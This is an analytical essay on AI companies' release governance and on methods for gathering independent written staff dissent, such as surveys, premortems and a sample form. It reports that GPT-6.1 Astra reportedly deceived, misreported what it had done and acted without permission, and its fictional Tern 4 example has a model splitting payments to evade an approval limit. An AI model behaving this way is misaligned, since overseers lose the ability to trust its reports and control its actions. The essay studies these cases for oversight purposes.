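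The scope of such a channel depends on how much the policy forbids, and Anthropic's policy now forbids less than it did. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances. For example, if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained.

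In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argued that it rests on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. This seems a little too harsh, because the procedural duties are fairly definite and an outside reviewer must check about once a year whether Anthropic has kept to the main ones. But he is right that the policy leaves much of the substance to the company's judgment. Under such a policy, few serious disagreements about safety will involve breaches, so a channel for reporting breaches will miss most of them.

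### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the people with a formal say before a release are the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership appoints them for one-year terms and can reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

The framework doesn't require the chair to follow the majority or to record who disagreed. If a group split four to three, leadership could receive one recommendation with one set of reasons and never learn that the vote was close. OpenAI does have to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the chair could include the minority's case or leave it out without breaking any rule.

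At OpenAI, the people who receive the advice also choose the advisers. This may be hard to avoid inside a company, and OpenAI says it wants diverse perspectives in the group. But a member who objects often might reasonably wonder whether they will be reappointed. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That makes sense when choosing safeguards, but it could discourage a member from writing simply that OpenAI shouldn't release the model.

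OpenAI says leadership can act without the group so that the group can't "filibuster", that is, block a launch by never finishing its work. The concern is fair, but the power is much broader than needed to address it, because leadership doesn't have to show that the group was stalling.

Other employees can raise concerns about how OpenAI is implementing the framework, as well as about violations of it. "Implementation" is broader than Anthropic's "noncompliance" and would probably cover an evaluator's concern that the tests were rushed. But employees have to raise concerns on their own initiative, just as they have to request a summary of the results. An employee who waits for the summary before writing anything learns the group's conclusion first, which makes their view less independent.

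The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership, so it could ask to see written dissent from staff, but nobody has to send it any unprompted.

OpenAI's newer documents change little. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI must draw on the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, where available and appropriate, when it writes down why a risk is acceptable. Other employees aren't mentioned, and the document refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on release decisions. Announcing the new framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 adds only that the company may take the conclusions of its safety reviews to the Safety Advisory Group and that a board committee oversees the process.

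### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company already had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

The announced changes concern the models and the environments they run in. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that OpenAI planned regular monitoring, more protection against dangerous cyber capabilities, and isolated training environments with limited internet access. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president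 of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. None of these accounts mentions a change in how staff give their views on a release.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. The 2025 version wasn't meant to cover a model like Astra. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that the model had reached Critical under the existing framework and described the safeguards that OpenAI now considered necessary.

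OpenAI had to decide what counted as "adequate" safeguards for its most dangerous model while the public rules were still out of date. It may well have chosen good ones. The people who had tested Astra and built its safeguards would have been worth asking then, but the published rules included no set point for them to give their views.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

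According to CNA's summary of the Journal's report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also reportedly continued tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

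This outcome is consistent with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas. The previous Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so its successor very likely needed such a report. OpenAI could use the report to argue that a model shows minimal signs of deception or that it reliably follows instructions. The test results would have undermined both arguments.

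It is harder to tell whether the formal procedure produced the decision. The news reports credit "researchers" and the "safety team", but Jain, who leads that work, is the only person they name. They don't reveal whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation or whether anyone in leadership wanted to launch anyway.

The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which must have been an inconvenient time to drop a launch. Even so, this was probably an easy case, because the researchers had test scores to support them and the model compared badly with one that OpenAI had already released. Independent written views are mainly meant to help evaluators who suspect a problem that no test has captured, and who would find it much harder to make their case.

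### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that the other four companies published in 2025, which they may since have revised, include less provision for internal challenge. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body must find the written argument for a model's safety adequate before general release if the model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. At Meta, a leadership team decides on release after research and product teams have reviewed the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines where needed. Neither framework appears to call for separate written views from reviewers or to protect a minority opinion.

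Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make release decisions. Employees can report concerns about the framework through existing channels, anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* makes particular people responsible for particular risks and mentions protections for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Both companies' provisions for raising concerns, like the reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI, are for employees who decide to speak up on their own.

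### What the published rules require

A company may do more than its published rules require. Anthropic has surveyed staff about what its models can do, and the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra voiced their views although no rule required OpenAI to ask for them. The outside assessors working inside OpenAI will also hold discussions with employees, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Any of the six companies could already be collecting written dissent under an unpublished internal procedure.

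A company may also do less than its rules require. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The lapses were noticed because the rules were specific enough to check, which is a good reason to write down a practice even when a company already follows it informally.

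The table covers only what the published texts require. "Not required" means the text contains no such duty, though the company may still do it. The duties listed for Anthropic apply only to Risk Reports, so they don't cover a release that falls between two reports.

| Company | Staff views in writing | Independent of each other | Collected before the recommendation | Answered | Passed to the board |
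|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Implied, since the feedback accompanies the report | Not required | No: after the draft, but before approval | Not required | Required, normally after approval |
| OpenAI | Not required; the advisory group's decision and reasoning must be documented | Not required | Not required | Not required for views on a release; OpenAI must investigate reported violations | Not required; a board committee can demand reports |
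| Google DeepMind (2025 text) | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Meta (2025 text) | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Microsoft (2025 text) | Not required; staff can report concerns | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| xAI (2025 text) | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

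## Choosing the people, the question and the form

A company collecting independent written views has to choose whom to ask, when, and what to put on the form. Anthropic has surveyed small groups of its staff before releases, though on a narrower question than whether to launch. Many of the problems with those surveys came from the wording of one question and from how the company treated the answers.

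### Whom to ask

A panel is most useful when its members know different things. The people who ran the tests know which tests they dropped and how hard they tried to make the model misbehave. The people who built the safeguards know which attacks still get through. Incident responders are easy to forget because most of their work starts after the launch, but they know whether anyone could shut the model off outside working hours.

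The panel also needs a few people who had no part in the launch, such as safety researchers who work on a different model. They will know fewer details, but they haven't spent months trying to get this model ready, and they may notice an assumption that everyone close to it has stopped questioning.

Anthropic's release process for Claude Opus 4.5 included a second opinion of this kind. According to Anthropic, one team tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received both documents. This is a real check on the first team's work, but a team that submits one document has to agree on its contents, so a doubt held by only one member may be left out.

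The head of the launch shouldn't choose the panel. A standing rule can name the roles for every release (such as the lead evaluator in each risk area and the engineer responsible for each major safeguard), and the facilitator can draw the outsiders by lot. The company then can't leave out a known sceptic without breaking its own rule. Security clearance requirements may shrink the pool for some questions.

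### How many people to ask

The right size for a panel depends on its purpose. A small panel does fairly well if the aim is to count verdicts. In the earlier calculation, a majority of nine was right only slightly more often than a majority of five.

A panel needs many more members to find a fact that few people know. Suppose 60 people worked on a model and three of them noticed the same problem. The chance that a random panel of nine includes none of the three is (51 × 50 × 49) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58), or 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of including at least one. That chance rises to 66% with 18 members and 88% with 30. Choosing people by role improves these odds if the problem lies where the company expects problems, but may not help much otherwise.

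A sensible compromise is to give the full form to 10 to 15 people and send everyone else who worked on the model a single question: "What do you know that the summary of the evidence leaves out?" A chief executive can read 15 one-page forms in an evening, and most of the people who get the single question will probably have nothing to add.

### Staff with a stake in the launch

Many employees of AI companies own shares or options, so a successful launch may make them richer. If a launch raised the company's value by 2%, someone with $1 million in shares would gain $20,000. But excluding every shareholder might leave hardly anyone who knows the model, and a disastrous launch would cost shareholders money too.

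A practical rule is to exclude only people whose bonus or promotion depends on this particular launch. The facilitator can still ask them for facts, but not for a verdict. Everyone else can declare their interests on the form, including interests that favour delay. For example, a safety team might get more staff if the company finds its safeguards inadequate. These declarations let the facilitator check whether the people with the most to gain from a launch are also the most confident in it, though declaring an interest doesn't remove its influence.

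### When to ask

The panel should write after the evidence is ready and before anyone circulates a recommendation. At OpenAI, the panel would write after staff finish the Safeguards Report and before the Safety Advisory Group gives its advice. If a report already contains an overall conclusion, the facilitator can send the panel a copy without it.

"Ready" is hard to define because the model keeps changing during the tests. For both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training and found that some did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomy. To be cautious, Anthropic counted the highest score that any version achieved. But an evaluator may have spent most of their time with a version that customers will never use. The form should therefore name the exact version up for release and ask respondents which version they tested.

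Deadlines are another difficulty. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own testing, partly under time pressure, and warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It didn't think this had created a significant risk for that model. But an evaluator in a hurry might know which result they wish they had time to recheck, and a form that arrives a few days before the decision lets them write it down. If important results come in after the deadline, the facilitator can send them to the whole panel, invite amendments, and keep the original answers.

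Since use by the company's own staff is also a release, it needs its own round of written views before that use begins.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic began to rely on staff opinion because its automated tests had become too easy. The company wanted to know whether a model could do all the work of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher, a threshold it called AI R&D-4. It could comfortably rule this out for models that scored below certain levels, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those levels. So the company also asked people who used the model whether it could do the job.

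The table compares three of these surveys. The results for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic. Those for Opus 4.6 come mostly from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic had shown it the survey questions. The results for Mythos Preview, a later model, come from *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic's system card. "Scaffolding" is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work.

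| Model | People asked | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | Can it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | None said yes, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools? | Five at first chose something other than "unlikely"; after follow-up, 15 said it was unlikely and one never answered directly |
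| Mythos Preview | 18 | Can it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer now, or after three months of work on its scaffolding? | One said it already could; four gave it a 50% chance after three months |

A strength of the Opus 4.5 survey is that, according to Anthropic, participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, taking notes and keeping transcripts. Most were among the 30 heaviest staff users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Heavy users know a model's failures well, but they may also like it more than their colleagues do, and it is hard to tell how this affected their answers.

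The rule for interpreting the answers was much weaker. Anthropic would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of its effect on productivity was below 3×. Anthropic could therefore have ruled it out even if eight of the 18 thought the model could do a junior researcher's whole job. A careful company should take the possibility seriously when that many informed people believe it. None of the 18 did, so the weak rule made no difference that time.

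The Opus 4.6 survey had a similar fault in its answer options. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 participants had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

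Five of the 16 chose a different answer at first, and Anthropic contacted them by direct message. Anthropic reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its system card then stated that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future scaffolding. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It considered the system card's claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it in its Risk Report.

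Misunderstandings are a fair reason to follow up with participants. But if an unclear question led some to forecast something easier than the threshold, it may have led others to forecast something harder. Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk, so corrections could only lower the count. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It called this a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

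The same asymmetry appeared with Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it suspected the numbers would go down if it clarified the question, and it may have been right, since the earlier answers had moved down. A company that expects clarification to help its case should still ask everyone to clarify, or at least a random sample of those who gave the answer that suited the company. It should also publish the first answers next to the revised ones.

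The survey's wording also made it fairly clear which answer the company expected. Its title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", named the stricter level of protection at stake, and its opening line described employees' answers as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was reasonable to explain the survey's purpose but suggested more neutral wording.

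METR's larger doubt was whether respondents can accurately judge how AI affects their work. This doubt came from its own randomised trials on AI and programmers' productivity. METR was especially sceptical of estimates of what a model could do at its best from people who had spent little time with it.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, based on other evidence that included its own tests and the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, and it made no redactions.) So the survey probably gave the right answer, but its faults would have mattered more for a model closer to being able to automate research.

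Even if nobody in a small sample holds a view, some of the wider staff may also hold it. If 17% of all technical staff had believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. A release panel needs people's reasons more than an estimate of overall staff opinion, because one person with a good reason can be enough to change the decision. A count of ticked boxes leaves out those reasons.

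When a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy at the time required a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic made this vague threshold matter less by deciding to write a report meeting that standard for every future frontier model beyond Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed it. This also puts less pressure on staff, because their answers no longer determine whether the company has to do the extra work.

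### Rating each topic before giving a verdict

One vague question about a whole model can lead people to answer from a general impression. To address this problem, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) propose the mediating assessments protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. People using the protocol rate separate parts of a decision before they consider the whole.

Under the protocol, the decision-maker first names a few topics that are critical to the decision. People then rate each topic separately, using only the evidence for that topic and without influencing one another. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the ratings are in, unless a fact emerges that would settle it at once, such as fraud at a company the board hopes to buy.

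In the example of a company takeover, the team investigating the deal ends each chapter of its report with a rating. The rating measures how strongly the evidence in that chapter favours or opposes the deal, regardless of the topic's importance. Board members then go through the chapters in order and decide whether to accept each rating, first individually and then as a group. At the end they see all the ratings together and discuss the deal as a whole.

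The idea comes from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli army, noticed that interviewers' overall impressions of recruits predicted their later performance poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall impressions had. An intuitive judgment made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. Kahneman and colleagues therefore allow intuitive judgment, but only after the separate scores have been given.

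Early impressions tend to stick, and people interpret later facts to fit them. A panel member who has seen a model behave well in alignment tests may judge its biology filter too generously, although the two have little to do with each other. If the form has a separate question about the filter, the member has to think about the evidence for it.

Numbers also help. At a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol, readers used to interpret words such as "strong" according to the impression they already had, so the firm now compares each founder with named founders it has met before. A release panel could likewise compare a model with earlier ones, asking whether the evidence for this filter is better or worse than it was for the last release.

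Kahneman and colleagues advise against giving each topic a fixed weight. They suggest treating some topics as make-or-break and putting those first. For a release, an untested safeguard against a severe harm might be one such topic, and no number of good ratings on other topics should offset it.

The evidence for the protocol is strongest in hiring, where dozens of studies have found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones. There is much less evidence for strategic decisions. Members of the venture capital firm believed that the protocol saved time and had improved several investments, but the authors concede that measurable effects will take years to assess. An army can also check its scores against the performance of thousands of recruits, while an AI company has only a few major releases a year to learn from. The analogy with hiring is still reasonable, and the method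 takes very little effort.

### Asking for probabilities and conditions

Ratings describe the evidence, but nobody can later prove that a "+2" was wrong. If staff instead give the probability of a definite event, such as "There is a 30% chance that outside testers get past the filter within 30 days of receiving access", the company can compare their answers with what happens. It can't do this with "The filter may be vulnerable", which will seem true whatever the testers do. Over many such forecasts, the company can also see whether the events to which a person gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

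Each question needs an event, a date and a person who will decide whether the event happened. The event also has to be common enough for the company to learn from the answers. A panel might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten thousand, but even ten releases without one would provide almost no evidence about whether that figure was right. It is better to ask about less severe events that could precede a catastrophe, such as a successful attack on a filter or an agent that exceeds its permissions.

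The company's decision can make the forecasts hard to check. If it cancels the launch, nobody will learn what would have happened in the first 90 days of use. If it strengthens the filter in response to a worrying forecast, the predicted attack may fail because the company acted on the forecast. The form should include at least one event that the company can observe even without a launch, and the facilitator should record any later change to the safeguards.

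People should also write what would change their minds. An evaluator who opposes a release because the filter stops only 95% of test attacks might support it at 99%, which gives the decision-maker something to fix. If the evaluator answers "nothing", the objection is probably to releasing such a model at all, and a better filter won't resolve it. Supporters should answer too, because someone who would withdraw approval after a single successful attack may be much less confident than their verdict suggests.

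### The premortem

A premortem is a way to find worries that don't fit a list of topics drawn up in advance. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes a leader who briefs a team on a plan and then announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally not mention for fear of seeming impolitic. They then take turns reading one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

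Klein's best example is a premortem on software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had been silent throughout a long first meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The premortem also brought out that the algorithm's developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

Advocates of the premortem often cite a 30% figure. According to Klein, research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989 found that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Collins reports in *The premortem*, a review of the research, that the 1989 experiment found about 30% more reasons and didn't assess their quality, so the word "correctly" goes beyond the finding. The experiment also compared treating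 an event as certain with treating it as possible, so it didn't test the full team exercise.

Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. As Collins summarises it, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

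People are often overconfident about plans, so lowering their confidence can be useful. But the experiment didn't establish how good the plan was, so we don't know whether the students' new level of confidence was more accurate. If a company used the premortem for one release and not the next, it might mistake the effect of the exercise for a difference between the models, so the form should have the same questions in the same order each time.

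A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff is closer to the problem of a release. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed, each for 45 minutes. Expert judges who didn't know which method each team had used found that premortem teams identified significantly more risks that were both original and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting the unexpected problems that had occurred in it. These results are better evidence than a raw count of reasons, but they come from one study of only about 20 teams.

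Panel members can probably do a premortem alone on a form. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 43 students evaluate a university's plan for responding to a security breach, either individually or with group discussion. They found no significant difference between the two versions in how much the exercise changed confidence in the plan. A study this small could easily miss a moderate difference, and it didn't measure which version produced better reasons. But writing alone preserves independence, which people lose in Klein's version when they start reading their lists aloud.

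Gandhi (2021) found that people who imagine their own future failure, as they do in a premortem, tend to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. Evaluators on a release panel might therefore write pages about determined attackers and little about a test they ran badly. Asking for at least two causes that the company could have prevented is a simple countermeasure, though apparently an untested one.

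Teams may also list many risks and then change nothing. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. Experience at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, was more favourable. According to EFCOG, a group of US energy contractors, a review of 39 premortems there over almost eight years concluded that the technique had greatly helped teams identify risks, though this was the users' own assessment.

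The form needs both a premortem and a verdict on the release. A premortem makes criticism easier to write because everyone has to imagine failure, including people who strongly favour the release, but this also hides who actually dissents.

### A sample form

The form below is for a fictional model called Tern 4, which can browse the web and carry out office tasks. The blank form fits on one page.

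> **Tern 4: your view before the release decision**
>
> The company proposes to release version 4.0-c to business customers on 12 May, with web access, the biology filter switched on, and human approval for payments. Please answer alone, from the evidence file dated 28 April, and return this form to the facilitator by 1 May. Don't discuss your verdict with anyone before then. You can revise it after the meeting, and the facilitator will keep both versions.
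>
> 1. What work did you do on this model, and on which version? Do you stand to gain or lose personally from the launch date?
> 2. For each topic, how strongly does the evidence favour or oppose this release? Ignore how important the topic is. Rate each from −3 (strongly opposes) to +3 (strongly favours), or write "don't know", and give one fact for each rating.
>    - The tests looked hard enough for dangerous abilities.
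>    - The biology filter stops serious misuse.
>    - The model stays within its permissions.
>    - We could detect and stop a serious incident within an hour.
> 3. What do you know or suspect that the evidence file leaves out? Which result do you trust least?
> 4. Imagine it is November and the release has gone badly wrong. List up to five causes, including at least two that we could have prevented.
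> 5. How likely is each event, from 0% to 100%?
>    - Outside testers get past the biology filter on at least one of 20 preset requests within 30 days of receiving access, whether or not we launch.
>    - If we launch as proposed, the incident team confirms within 90 days that the model made a payment without human approval.
> 6. What should we do: release as proposed, release under other conditions (which?), delay, or not release? Give your main reason.
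> 7. What finding or change would alter your answer to question 6? How long would it take to get?
> 8. Before you filled in this form, did you learn what anyone else thinks we should do?

Question 6 comes late so that people rate the evidence and imagine a failure before they commit to a verdict. The facilitator can use question 8 to identify which views to treat with more caution, though it doesn't restore a member's independence. The form leaves out the respondent's name, which the facilitator records separately when the respondent needs protection from the decision-maker.

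Suppose the engineer who tested the payment controls gives permissions a −2 because the model twice split a payment into smaller ones that fell below the approval limit. She estimates a 25% chance of an unapproved payment within 90 days, and would support the launch if the limit applied to daily totals, a change that would take four days. Her answer gives the decision-maker a specific fault, an estimate the company can check, and a possible fix. She might have answered only "mostly" if the form had asked whether she was comfortable with the launch.

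Filling in the form might take 45 minutes, so a panel of 12 would spend nine working hours on it in total. Before using it on a live decision, the facilitator can have three or four people fill it in for a model the company released last year, then ask each what they took the questions to mean. If one thinks "a serious incident" means any customer complaint and another thinks it means a death, the wording needs work.

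## Rank, retaliation and the choice of anonymity

A good form is of little use if people don't write what they think. The engineer in the Tern 4 example has to tell her superiors, days before a launch they want, that a control her colleagues built doesn't work. She may keep quiet because she fears what will happen to her, or because she expects nobody to act on what she writes. Withholding her name from the decision-maker can reduce the fear, but it won't convince her that anyone will act.

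### Why employees stay silent

In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken published a theory of "organizational silence", in which many employees know about a problem but nobody tells the people in charge. They argued that employees come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or futile, partly by watching and talking to one another. *Sounds of Silence*, an NYU Stern article on the same idea, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

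Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs, recruited from part-time MBA classes, for 25 to 45 minutes each. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. The subject they avoided most was the poor performance of a colleague or superior (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). An objection to a release can easily involve both, since saying that a filter is too weak also implies criticism of the people who built it.

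Interviewees could give more than one reason for their silence. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship they relied on, and 22.5% feared retaliation, such as losing their job or a promotion. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and a fifth didn't want to harm or embarrass someone else.

Anonymity should help people who fear being labelled, damaging a relationship or facing retaliation, as long as nobody works out who they are. It doesn't help people who think speaking up is futile, and may discourage them further, because a company can't easily reply to someone it can't identify. It also doesn't protect the colleague whose work the comment criticises.

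The interviews are more useful for understanding why people stay silent than for measuring how common silence is. The 40 participants were volunteers from MBA classes, and people with a story to tell may have been more likely to volunteer. The interviews also suggest that silence is often collective. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A manager who hears nothing from a whole team may conclude that there is no problem.

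Some people stay silent without feeling much fear. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and several surveys to study beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They found that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their observation that people sometimes experience this reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. The blog post From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five beliefs, which are roughly these:

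- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

A written request from the company weakens several of these beliefs even when the author's name is on the form. The engineer isn't going over anyone's head, because the company asked her. She isn't embarrassing anyone in a meeting, and she doesn't need proof, because she is being asked what she suspects. But the beliefs may change slowly. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes them as absorbed over time from dealing with authority, so a new recruit may bring them from an earlier job.

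Asking staff for their opinions can also fail when the person asking has already punished dissent. *Employee Silence Is Not Always Consent* (2018) describes a senior executive at a financial company whose new boss had fired people who challenged him or her. When the boss later announced a plan at a staff meeting and went around the room asking for opinions, the executive kept his to himself.

### Leaders who feel powerful

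Power can also change how the leader behaves. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) reported three experiments with teams, most of them student teams. In each, some leaders first wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone.

In the first, 20 teams spent about 80 minutes on a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Teammates estimated that leaders who had written about power talked 33% of the time, compared with 19% for other leaders, and rated them as less open to ideas. Teams whose leaders had written about power met 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

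The second experiment used a hidden profile task, in which 48 teams of three had to solve a murder and eight of the clues were each known to only one member. In some teams, one member wore a name tag saying "LEADER". When that leader had written about power, 3 of 12 teams found the murderer, compared with 9 of 12 when the leader had written about shopping for groceries. In teams without an official leader, the writing task made no significant difference. Tost and colleagues conclude that people defer to a domineering member only if that member holds a formal position, as a chief executive does.

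In the third, 38 teams of four chose a chief financial officer. None of the nine teams whose leader had written about power picked the best candidate, compared with five of the nine whose leader hadn't. The gap disappeared when the leader's instructions included a reminder that everyone had something unique to contribute.

These are large effects for a few sentences of writing, and they come from few teams. The talking times are also participants' estimates, because nobody recorded the conversations.

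A more serious reason for caution is that Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an investigation into alleged research misconduct (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). The case centred on other papers, but Many Co-Authors, a project that publishes her co-authors' unvetted answers about where the data in their joint papers came from, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all three of these experiments. None of this shows that the results are wrong, but they deserve little weight until other researchers have replicated them.

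The case for written views doesn't depend on these experiments. Tost and colleagues cite earlier field studies in which teams with larger differences in power learned less. A leader can't talk over forms that the panel has already filled in, whatever the reason leaders talk too much. The reminder is worth trying too, because it adds only two sentences to the chief executive's briefing.

### Fear and futility at AI companies

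Shares give staff a stake in a launch, but they can also make it costly to object. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million in shares if she left this year, and she thinks objecting would raise her chance of losing her job by one percentage point. Objecting then costs her $10,000 on average, while most of the benefit of a safer release goes to other people. If confidentiality cuts the added risk to a tenth of a point, the cost falls to $1,000. But if she is sure that nobody will act on her form, she would waste even the 45 minutes it takes to fill in.

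In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would remove some of the harsher terms, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). The agreements applied to people who were leaving, so they didn't stop anyone from objecting internally, but current employees could reasonably have drawn conclusions from them about how the company treated its critics.

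In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to stop using agreements to suppress criticism about risks. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously, while most of the former employees gave their names. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the idea that people speak more openly when the company has less power over them.

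The letter also showed how anonymity and secrecy can make concerns harder to assess. Platformer noted that the letter gave few details, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organisers, had made only one specific complaint in an accompanying news story. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Outsiders had no way to judge what those employees knew. OpenAI said it valued rigorous debate, and it had set up a hotline for anonymous concerns.

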